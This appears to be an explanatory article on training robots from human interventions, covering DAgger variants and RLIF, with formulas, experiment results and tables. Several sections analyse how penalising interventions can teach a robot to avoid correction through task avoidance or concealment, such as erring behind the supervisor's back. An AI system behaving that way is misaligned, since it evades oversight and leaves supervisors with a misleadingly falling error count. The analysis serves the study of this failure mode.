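# Training robots from human interventions, and when it teaches them to avoid correction

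## What an intervention tells a learning robot

Robots that learn their behaviour from data still make mistakes after training, so a person often watches the robot at work and steps in when something goes wrong. An intervention is any act by which this supervisor stops or overrides the robot while it runs. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* gives the example of a person who instinctively stops a kitchen robot or guides it away when it reaches for the wrong object or is about to spill something. Engineers traditionally treated interventions as failures and tried to reduce them. More recently, researchers have also used them as training data, because they take the supervisor little extra effort and tend to happen where the robot performs badly.

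Interventions differ in how much the supervisor does. An emergency stop only halts the robot. In a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot for a time and then hands control back, and the actions the supervisor takes while steering are the correction.

### Moment, halt and correction

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a rally car that drives itself around a track while an expert monitors it. When the car starts to skid towards the edge, the expert takes the wheel, brings the car back and lets go. This takeover includes the moment the expert acted, the halt to what the car was doing, and the correction that recovered it. The correction shows how to get out of a skid, and the timing shows that the expert was content with the car near the middle of the track but not near the edge, so the middle is the better place to be.

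A halt is the least informative kind of intervention. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that it shows that a behaviour should not continue, but not what the robot should have done instead. After an emergency stop, the robot can learn only from the halt and its timing.

A person may step in because the robot has stopped making progress, rather than because its last action was bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and compared each action the robot chose with the one a separately trained, competent policy would have chosen. By that measure, the robot's actions looked about equally good whether or not the person was stepping in, but people took over after progress had levelled off or reversed. Eight people and a simulated robot are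 weak evidence about other settings, such as driving, where a person must react to a skid at once. Bıyık adds that people may stop a robot before it has made any error, because they expect one. The meaning of an intervention's timing therefore depends on the intervention rule, which is the set of conditions under which this particular supervisor steps in, whether or not anyone has written them down.

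The correction itself is often mediocre. In the same experiment, the corrections scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations. Some also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping from the left when the robot was learning to grasp from the right. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it optimally. They imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver intervenes at a good moment, but a car that only copied the braking would keep driving into situations that call for it.

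*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) notes that methods that learn from interventions usually discard the periods when the supervisor does nothing, even though a supervisor who could have stepped in and did not has given some indication of what they think of the robot's behavior.

### States, policies and returns

A robot works in a loop. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of a car or the locations of objects on a table. The robot observes some or all of that state and takes an action. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into an action.

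Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy. The robot receives a number, the reward, at every step, and training aims to produce a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of −1 ten steps away counts as about −0.35.

Much of the work then falls to the value function, an estimate of the return still to come. In the form written Q, it gives the return that follows if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and obeys its policy π from then on:

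$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Through the value function, a penalty lowers the estimated value of the actions that regularly precede it. Entering a bend too fast may bring no immediate penalty, but if one regularly follows ten steps later, the estimated value of entering fast will fall and the policy will shift to a slower entry.

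Learning algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the behaviour of the current policy, so it can't keep using old recordings once the policy changes. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from data that older policies or people produced. This matters for interventions because a recording with takeovers mixes the robot's steps with the person's, and because the person's time is expensive. Pronovost and colleagues cite the reuse of old intervention data as a major practical reason to work off-policy.

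### Copying demonstrations, and why small errors grow

Often nobody can write down a good reward. For driving, it would have to score how good the driving is at every instant. Imitation learning avoids this problem by copying an expert. In its simplest version, behavioural cloning, the expert performs the task, the designer records pairs of states and actions, and an ordinary prediction algorithm learns to output the expert's action for each state.

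The weakness is that a robot's predictions determine what it sees next. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up slightly off the line, where the expert never drove and the recordings contain little useful guidance, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. By contrast, a program that misreads a letter on one scanned envelope still gets the same next envelope it would have gotten otherwise.

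Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

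The bound grows with the square of T because the first slip can happen at any of T steps, and the robot may then incur a penalty at every remaining step. A lap in the racing game used for the experiments takes roughly 1,000 decisions. If a clone errs once in 10,000 decisions, the bound allows an extra penalty of 100 per lap, whereas a driver who returned to the line immediately after every slip would incur about 0.1. This is a worst case, and the penalty is smaller on many tasks. But the bound cannot be tightened in general, because on some problems the penalty does grow with the square of T.

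In the racing game, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not teach the controller how to recover from its own mistakes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it would get stuck against obstacles because its training data had no examples of how to get away from them.

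### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts like behavioural cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the expert labels each state along the way with the action it should have taken. These labelled states are added to the earlier data, a new policy is trained on all of it, and the process repeats. After N rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the policy had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

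The guarantee, under some technical conditions on the learning algorithm and given enough rounds, is that at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

so the extra cost grows with T and no longer with its square, provided that u stays small. That proviso carries a lot of weight. The quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Where an expert can undo any slip within a few steps, u is a modest constant. Where one slip ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the square is back.

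The two error rates are also measured on different states. In the cloning bound, ε refers to the expert's states. In DAgger's bound, ε_N refers to states that the successive learners reached, including awkward ones where the right actions may be harder to learn. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) raises this objection and constructs a case in which plain demonstrations lead to the best policy while DAgger can settle on a worse one, however much data it gets. In the paper's simulated grid worlds with a faultless supervisor, DAgger clearly beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model, but its lead disappeared with a much more flexible model and enough data.

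### From labels to takeovers

DAgger assumes an expert who can name the right action in any state on request. A planning program can do this, but a person in a moving car mostly cannot, as *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains. In the plain version of DAgger, the learner drives while the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. People steer by turning the wheel a little, watching the car respond, and adjusting. Without that response, they cannot tell whether they have turned too much. Spencer and colleagues describe the resulting labels as late and then exaggerated.

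DAgger can give the expert some control by tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide whether the car executes the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly and colleagues argue that this may be no improvement, because a car that obeys the expert only part of the time feels as if it lags, and people respond to lag by over-correcting. In aviation, such over-corrections can set an aircraft oscillating. Throughout training, a half-trained policy also has partial or complete control of a real vehicle.

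The person could label the recording afterwards, at leisure. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues used imitation learning to get a small quadrotor to steer between trees in a real forest. Laskey and colleagues report that this work recommended showing the human expert slowed-down video, and they tried something similar on a robot arm that had to push one object clear of a cluster. Ten students each trained the arm in two ways. In one, they gave all 60 demonstrations by remote control. In the other, the last 40 were recordings of the robot's own attempts, which the students labelled from half-speed video. Policies trained the first way succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained the second way about 40%.

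Part of the gap may come from the harder states that the robot reached. But when five of the students drove the arm by remote control and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface, the correlation was only 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. This was a pilot study with one task, but the arm was bolted down and the video ran slowly, so time pressure cannot fully explain the mismatch. People seem to be bad at saying what commands they would give when they are not controlling the robot.

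A takeover avoids most of these problems. The person has full control for an unbroken stretch, including when the danger is greatest, and feels the result of each action. HG-DAgger redesigns DAgger around takeovers, which have since become a common form of supervision for learning robots. The drawback is that states now get labels only when the supervisor decides to take over.

### Three ways for the count to fall

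Researchers can also easily record how often the supervisor has to take over. Spencer and colleagues expect this rate to fall as the learner improves, and their goal is a robot good enough that the expert need not intervene. Luo and colleagues go further and give the robot a negative reward for each intervention.

But what does a lower count show? Suppose the kitchen robot carries 100 glasses to the table in a week and starts to tip 10 of them, and the person beside it steps in 8 times. The next week there are only 4 interventions. Any of these histories would produce that number:

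| | Glasses carried | Glasses tipped | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| The robot errs less | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| The robot does less of the task | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| The person sees fewer of the errors | 100 | 10 | 4 |

The third row of results is task avoidance: the robot causes few interventions by staying away from the situations in which the task is done. The last is concealment, where the mistakes happen in places or in ways that the supervisor is less likely to notice. The word implies no intent. If tipping a glass behind the person's back brings no penalty and tipping it in front of them does, training will favour routes behind the person's back, with no plan to deceive anywhere in the policy. (Real counts are messier than the table, because people also step in when nothing was about to go wrong.)

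Training a robot to cause fewer interventions trains it to avoid being corrected. This is what its designer wanted if the robot causes fewer interventions by tipping fewer glasses. But if each intervention subtracts one point and nothing else affects the reward, all three of the later weeks score −4, ignoring discounting, and the objective gives no reason to prefer the first of them. Pronovost and colleagues argue that methods of this kind assume, usually without saying so, that the supervisor's interventions rule out every behaviour except the one that does the task well, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

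## Copying the correction: HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) is the simplest way to learn from takeovers. The robot copies what the person did while in control. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new methods in 2026.

### One round of training

Training starts with behavioural cloning, so the robot already has some competence when supervision begins. Kelly and colleagues do this because an untrained policy would wander into states the robot will never visit once it has learned the task, and corrections collected there would be wasted.

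The policy then runs while the person watches. Write $x_t$ for the state at time *t*, and *P* for the permitted set, which contains all the states the person considers safe. The gate decides who is in control:

$$g(x_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_t\notin P\\ 0 & \text{if } x_t\in P\end{cases}$$

Nobody writes *P* down. It exists only in the person's judgement, so the gate is simply the intervention rule in mathematical form. In round *i*, the robot executes

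$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the current learned policy and $o_t$ is what the robot observes of the state. Because *g* is always 0 or 1, this is a switch and never a blend of the two. The formula also records that the person sees more than the robot. If a driver brakes for something that the car's sensors miss, the car receives an example of braking that nothing in its observations explains.

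Once the person has brought the robot back to a safe state, they hand control back. The new data from the round is

$$D_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t)=1,\ x_t\in\xi_i\}$$

where $\xi_i$ contains every state visited in that round's runs. The condition $g(x_t)=1$ keeps the person's actions during takeovers and drops everything the robot did by itself. As in DAgger, the designer adds $D_i$ to the earlier data, including the original demonstrations, and retrains.

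### Doubt

HG-DAgger also produces an estimate of where the finished policy is likely to fail. The policy is an ensemble, which means that several neural networks each propose an action. Their proposals tend to agree in situations that the training data covers well and to scatter elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call a measure of this scatter the policy's doubt:

$$d_N(o_t)=\lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t)\rVert_2$$

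Here $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal contains the variance of each output. If the proposed steering angles have a variance of 0.03 and the proposed speeds 0.04, the doubt is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$.

Each time the person takes over, the system logs the doubt at that moment. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten values. Kelly and colleagues use only the late entries because they come from policies that resemble the finished one.

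To test the threshold τ, they started a trained driving policy in simulated states where doubt was above or below it, drawing the positions, headings and speeds from the same narrow range. When it started above the threshold, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre and left the road about 20 times as often. They used τ only to evaluate the policy, but suggested that a later system could hand control to a more cautious controller when doubt is high.

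### The driving experiments

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The cars stood about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers, including the vehicle's speed and the distance to the next car in each lane, and returned a steering angle and a speed.

Kelly and colleagues trained an initial policy on 10,000 of the expert's actions, then refined it separately with more cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. Each method had five rounds of about 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because by then the policy could stay safe without the expert taking over.

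In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. It chose at random who controlled each step, and the expert's share fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the fifth. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the growing sense of lag made the expert's labels worse, but they did not test this explanation separately.

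Kelly and colleagues then repeated the training on a real car with simulated obstacles. One driver, who could see the obstacles, supervised the policy through a second steering wheel, while a safety driver monitored the car. On five test layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so a single incident could have changed the ranking of DAgger and HG-DAgger. The researchers warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and treat the result as a reason for further testing. They also say HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react to it quickly.

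### No penalty for being interrupted

Since a takeover usually marks a problem, it would be natural to assume that HG-DAgger trains the robot away from whatever caused it. It does not. With squared error, a common choice for continuous actions, the training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. Every term compares the policy's action with something the person did. No term represents the interruption, and the robot's actions just before it are not in the dataset. The moment of takeover does go into the doubt log, but the log has no influence on the policy.

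HG-DAgger therefore creates no direct pressure to avoid the supervisor. If the kitchen robot tips glasses both in front of the person and behind their back, the takeovers in front produce more examples of how to carry a glass, and nothing in the loss favours the route behind the person. The mistakes behind the person's back still harm training somewhat, because they produce no corrections. As the visible mistakes disappear, the unseen ones can make up a growing share of the rest, and the falling number of takeovers will make the robot look better than it is.

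### Recovering from mistakes without avoiding them

A robot that learns only from corrections may learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them, like the car that copied its safety driver's braking. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, says that HG-DAgger learns how to recover from errors but not how to stay within the target area. That is a little too strong, since the original demonstrations remain in the dataset and show the robot how to stay there. But every example added after the first round starts in a state that the person already considered bad.

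How much this matters depends on how late the person steps in. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect on a simulated humanoid body. A program played the expert and took over once the policy's recent actions differed from its own by more than a set threshold. Raising the threshold delayed the takeover. HG-DAgger policies trained on late takeovers earned about 20% less reward than those trained on early ones, and their runs ended prematurely about three times as often, although the datasets were the same size. A program delays more regularly than a person would, but people also delayed without prompting when Zhu and colleagues had them supervise simulated cars. Some did not react in time, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would correct it. Supervisors probably wait more often as a policy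 improves and they come to trust it, so the later rounds of HG-DAgger may well contain the latest takeovers.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* that training on many late corrections can also make a robot more likely to perform recovery motions when nothing is wrong, because a correction that begins after an error contains recovery motions as well as useful work. Their operators wore a headset that drew the robot arm's next planned movements in the space in front of it, so they could take over before the error happened. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery motions as policies trained on ordinary corrections.

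The full system also succeeded more often than HG-DAgger on real manipulation tasks, averaging 70.3% against 44.0% with one type of policy and 76.9% against 57.8% with another. We can't credit all of those gains to earlier takeovers, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the loss. While the person was steering, the system recorded what the policy planned to do, and training then pushed the policy towards the person's movements and away from those plans.

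The robot also inherits the expert's faults, because the loss treats each correction as the right answer, however clumsy. If one correction passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, a simple policy trained with squared error may learn the average and steer straight at the obstacle. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) object that methods of this kind assume a teacher who can always correct bad behaviour, which may not hold when non-experts train the robot. For the same reason, Luo and colleagues use deliberately suboptimal experts when they compare their penalty-based method with DAgger-style copying.

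### Keeping the robot's own steps

Discarding everything the robot did can make training less effective even when the corrections are good. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, studied tasks with bottlenecks, which are stretches where only a precise sequence of actions will work, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. A policy retrained without its own earlier steps may behave differently in the next round and make new mistakes in situations where the person has not yet shown it what to do.

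Their argument treats the person as an editor of the robot's runs. Through takeovers, the person chooses a distribution *q* over whole runs τ (a different use of the letter from the doubt threshold):

$$q=\arg\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p_\pi\bigr)$$

*R*(τ) is the return of a run, $p_\pi$ is the distribution of runs that the policy produces alone, and the KL term grows as *q* moves away from $p_\pi$. A person who steps in only at the bottleneck raises the return and leaves the rest of the run unchanged, which keeps the KL term small. HG-DAgger then discards the part of the run where the person did not step in.

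Mandlekar and colleagues train on both the robot's steps and the person's corrections, and give the corrections more weight. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, stores the two separately and draws equal numbers from each during training. If a dataset has 900 robot steps and 100 correction steps, each correction step counts nine times as much as a robot step.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading the coffee machine. Each operator first gave 30 demonstrations, then supervised three rounds. Each round added about a third as many human-controlled steps as the initial demonstrations contained. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of extra data by giving complete demonstrations.

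| Training method | Threading, 1 operator | Coffee machine, 3 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| All steps, corrections weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, keeping the robot's steps helped only when the corrections also received more weight. The weighted method kept its advantage when Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the data collected during HG-DAgger's rounds, reaching 87.3% and 85.6%, so the difference comes mostly from how the method uses the data. The success rates are those of the best saved version of each policy, which makes all the methods look better than they are, and four operators are too few to show how much people vary.

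The robot's steps include the ones that led up to each takeover, so the loss trains the robot to copy those too. Mandlekar and colleagues intend this. Copying these steps encourages the robot to return to places where it has corrections to draw on, which is close to the opposite of avoiding the supervisor. This makes sense when an arm misses the slot with a pod and can try again, but it would be a poor choice for a car if the steps before the takeover were the start of a skid.

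### Letting the robot request help

HG-DAgger requires someone to watch the robot all the time, which becomes impractical when one person supervises several robots. Alternatively, software on the robot can decide when to call the person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists these robot-gated requests and human-gated takeovers as separate branches of interactive imitation that balance coverage, safety and expert effort differently.

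Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two triggers. One is novelty, which they measure much as Kelly and colleagues measure doubt, by how far an ensemble's proposed actions disagree. Novelty alone would miss familiar states that are difficult anyway, such as the moment when a ring must fit over a peg. The other trigger is therefore risk. The designers train a value function $Q_G$ that estimates the discounted probability that the current policy will still reach its goal, and define

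$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_G(s,a)$$

The robot calls the person when either quantity exceeds its threshold. The designer chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited so far exceed it. The person keeps control until the policy's proposed actions are close to theirs and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit. This makes takeovers longer but less frequent. As in HG-DAgger, the policy learns only from the person's actions.

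In simulation, a robot had to place a ring over a peg. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for cloning. With either trigger removed, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. But in successful training episodes, the person performed about 44 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 20 under HG-DAgger, so some of ThriftyDAgger's lead may come from having more corrections to copy. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

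ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger was clearest when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they couldn't play because they had to watch all three robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants also intervened less often with ThriftyDAgger (7.9 times, compared with 10.6).

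When the robot hands over control, it usually discards its own plan. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows the plan to the person first, for example by marking on an image where it would pick up a bolt and where it would insert it. The person can approve the plan, which turns it into a new demonstration with almost no effort. They can also reject it and show the right action. If the plan would have accomplished a different task, such as picking up the yellow bolt when the command was for the red one, they can relabel it as a demonstration of that task.

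These judgements also help to set the threshold for requests. The designer can choose a target sensitivity, which is the share of the robot's bad plans that reach the person before the robot acts on them. Estimating it is awkward, because nobody checks the plans that the robot carries out without asking. ASkDAgger fills in the missing verdicts with a statistical model of how failure depends on uncertainty, and it also requests help at random with probability *p*, so that some confident plans get checked. If the threshold alone catches a share $\sigma_\gamma$ of the bad plans, the expected total is

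$$\sigma=\sigma_\gamma+p\,(1-\sigma_\gamma)$$

With *p* = 0.2 and a target of 90%, the threshold itself has to catch 87.5%.

Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies for each of several simulated tabletop tasks. ASkDAgger performed as well as or better than ThriftyDAgger and similar methods, with far fewer actions demonstrated from scratch by the person. It did particularly well with objects that the training commands didn't mention, because relabelled mistakes had supplied examples of them. Sensitivity stayed near its target in simulation and on a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. The method suits decisions that a person has time to inspect, such as where to grasp, but would be hard to use for continuous steering. Luijkx and colleagues did not run a participant study to measure the teacher's mental load.

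ASkDAgger trains its policy to copy approved or demonstrated actions. It records a rejected plan as −1 but does not use that number to penalize the policy. The number helps set the threshold and determines how often training revisits an example, with recent, confident mistakes among those it revisits most often.

### What changes when the robot controls the request

HG-DAgger misses mistakes that the person does not notice, while a robot-gated method misses those that its own estimates do not flag. The person is unlikely to catch these, since they may be busy elsewhere. The networks in an ensemble can all choose the same wrong action, particularly if they learned from the same flawed examples. ASkDAgger's random requests partly address this, but the person then spends time on plans that were mostly fine.

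Requests for help can also come late. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) has the robot ask for help when its task progress, as scored by a general-purpose model, drops or plateaus. This works with almost any policy, but the robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the plateau is long enough to trigger a request. The paper acknowledges that this delay limits the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

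With HG-DAgger, a fall in takeovers is at least some evidence that the person has seen fewer problems. The number of interventions in ThriftyDAgger mostly reflects its budget, because, as Luijkx and colleagues point out, it aims for the same share of requests for help however well the policy performs. A request also doesn't show that the person disapproved of anything, unless they also get to judge the robot's plan.

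Neither ThriftyDAgger nor ASkDAgger trains the policy to make fewer requests. If a designer added a penalty for each request, the policy could score better by acting in ways that keep the estimated risk low, whether or not it made fewer mistakes.

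## Charging the intervention as a cost: RLIF

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did before a takeover, including the mistake that led to it. Reinforcement learning can use those steps if the designer treats the intervention as a penalty. This trains the robot to cause fewer interventions, and nobody has to write a reward for the task.

### Driving until someone steps in

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) taught a two-seater electric car to follow a lane using a single camera. The reward was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the return roughly measured how far the car got on its own. Takeovers carried no penalty and lowered the return only by cutting off further reward.

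The better of two versions drove the whole 250-metre road without a takeover after 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road.

The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the car's performance, such as when another driver wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues provided an undo command for these cases, which removed the episode and restored the earlier policy. They also warned that the car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, and that the training signal would weaken as interventions became rare.

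Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, worked with a small wheeled robot on sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway. Developers of self-driving vehicles call such a takeover a disengagement. From the recordings, a neural network learned to predict disengagements. It received the current camera image and a sequence of *H* planned steering actions, and returned the probability $\hat d$ of being disengaged at each step. To drive, the robot compared thousands of possible sequences, chose the one with the lowest total

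$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat d_{t+h}$$

and carried out its first action before planning again.

The training data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of sidewalk outside that data, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 for a cloned policy. Kahn and colleagues also tried the learning algorithm from the lane-following car, but changed the reward to −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. That policy averaged 2.0 metres.

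RLIF uses almost the same reward, so this result is discouraging. But the algorithm had to learn from a fixed set of recordings from several different policies, and Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code. The failure may be due more to the learning algorithm than to the reward.

Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will also do its task. In their experiment, the robot controlled only its steering, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still. The lane-following car was rewarded for speed, so it earned nothing by standing still. RLIF does not limit the robot to steering or reward it for speed.

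### How RLIF labels a run

RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. It gives each recorded step a reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the supervisor intervenes at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty goes to the last action before the intervention. The robot gets no reward for completing the task or making progress. Every step stays in the dataset, including those the person performed during the takeover.

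Suppose a car enters a bend too fast. The policy chooses the actions at steps 0 to 4, and the person takes the wheel at step 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a value of 0 for everything after the takeover, the run looks like this:

| Step | In control | What HG-DAgger keeps | RLIF's reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Policy | Nothing | 0 | −0.656 |
| 1 | Policy | Nothing | 0 | −0.729 |
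| 2 | Policy | Nothing | 0 | −0.81 |
| 3 | Policy | Nothing | 0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | Policy | Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| 5 onwards | Person | The person's actions | 0 | 0 |

Like HG-DAgger, RLIF stores the person's actions, but the last column is more important. Entering the bend fast at step 0 now has a return of −0.656, which pushes the policy toward entering more slowly.

One run cannot show which of the five actions was the mistake. The first might have been harmless, and the error might have come at step 3. Training resolves this by comparing many runs. If others start the same way and end without a takeover, the estimated value of the first action rises back towards 0, while an action that regularly precedes takeovers keeps its low value. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, which would give step 0 a return of −0.961. At that setting, a single run barely distinguishes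 early actions from late ones, so training has to rely almost entirely on comparing runs to identify the mistake.

The returns in the table describe what happened on one occasion, under the policy of that day. An off-policy algorithm instead moves each estimate towards a target that depends on the current policy:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\; r_t+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

This leaves out a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy trying different actions. If later training teaches the policy to brake at step 4, the estimated value of the recorded action at step 3 rises above −0.9, because the current policy could still save the car from there. The estimate improves without the person having to supervise that bend again.

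Luo and colleagues use an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, which trains several value functions in parallel and can perform many updates for each new step of experience. RLIF changes only the labels on the data and leaves RLPD unmodified, so another off-policy algorithm could replace RLPD.

Training also starts with demonstrations, 10 for one simulated task and 50 for each of the other two, all labelled with a reward of 0.

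### A supervisor who judges better than they act

For the simulated experiments, Luo and colleagues needed a program that could play the supervisor. They built it from two parts. An expert policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ performs the corrections, and a reference value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ judges whether the robot needs one. The program intervenes with probability

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

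where β is about 0.95. In words, it usually steps in when the expert's action would be better than the robot's by more than the margin δ. In practice, Luo and colleagues found that a ratio worked well in place of a fixed margin. With the ratio at 0.97, if the expert's action is worth 100, the program usually intervenes when the robot's action is worth less than 97.

The program misses one bad action in 20 and interrupts one acceptable action in 20. These errors add noise, but the average penalty is still 0.95 for a bad action and 0.05 for an acceptable one, so the robot can learn to tell them apart.

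Splitting the supervisor in two makes it possible to simulate someone who judges the robot well but operates it poorly. In one task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a target orientation. A person might be very bad at this by remote control but still see that the robot is about to drop the pen. RLIF can, in principle, learn from that judgement and become better at the task than the person.

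Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares, where the robot had to follow a particular route from one corner to the opposite corner. The problem was small enough that they could compute the values exactly. The values based on the intervention penalties differed from the true values but led to the same route.

### The simulated experiments

The main experiments used the pen task and two simulated bodies that had to move forward, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Training ran for 100 rounds of five attempts each. The experts ranged from excellent to very poor. Scores on the pen task are success rates in per cent. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and some policies exceeded it.

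| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Pen, 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| Pen, 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Walker2d, 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 |
| Walker2d, 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
| Walker2d, 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
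| Hopper, 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 |

The gap between RLIF and HG-DAgger is largest when the expert is worst. On Walker2d with a 20% expert, RLIF scored about 103, while HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, scored about 12. A policy cloned from the initial demonstrations alone scored 44, so the poor expert's corrections made HG-DAgger considerably worse than no intervention would have. With the best Walker2d expert, HG-DAgger under random interventions slightly outscored RLIF.

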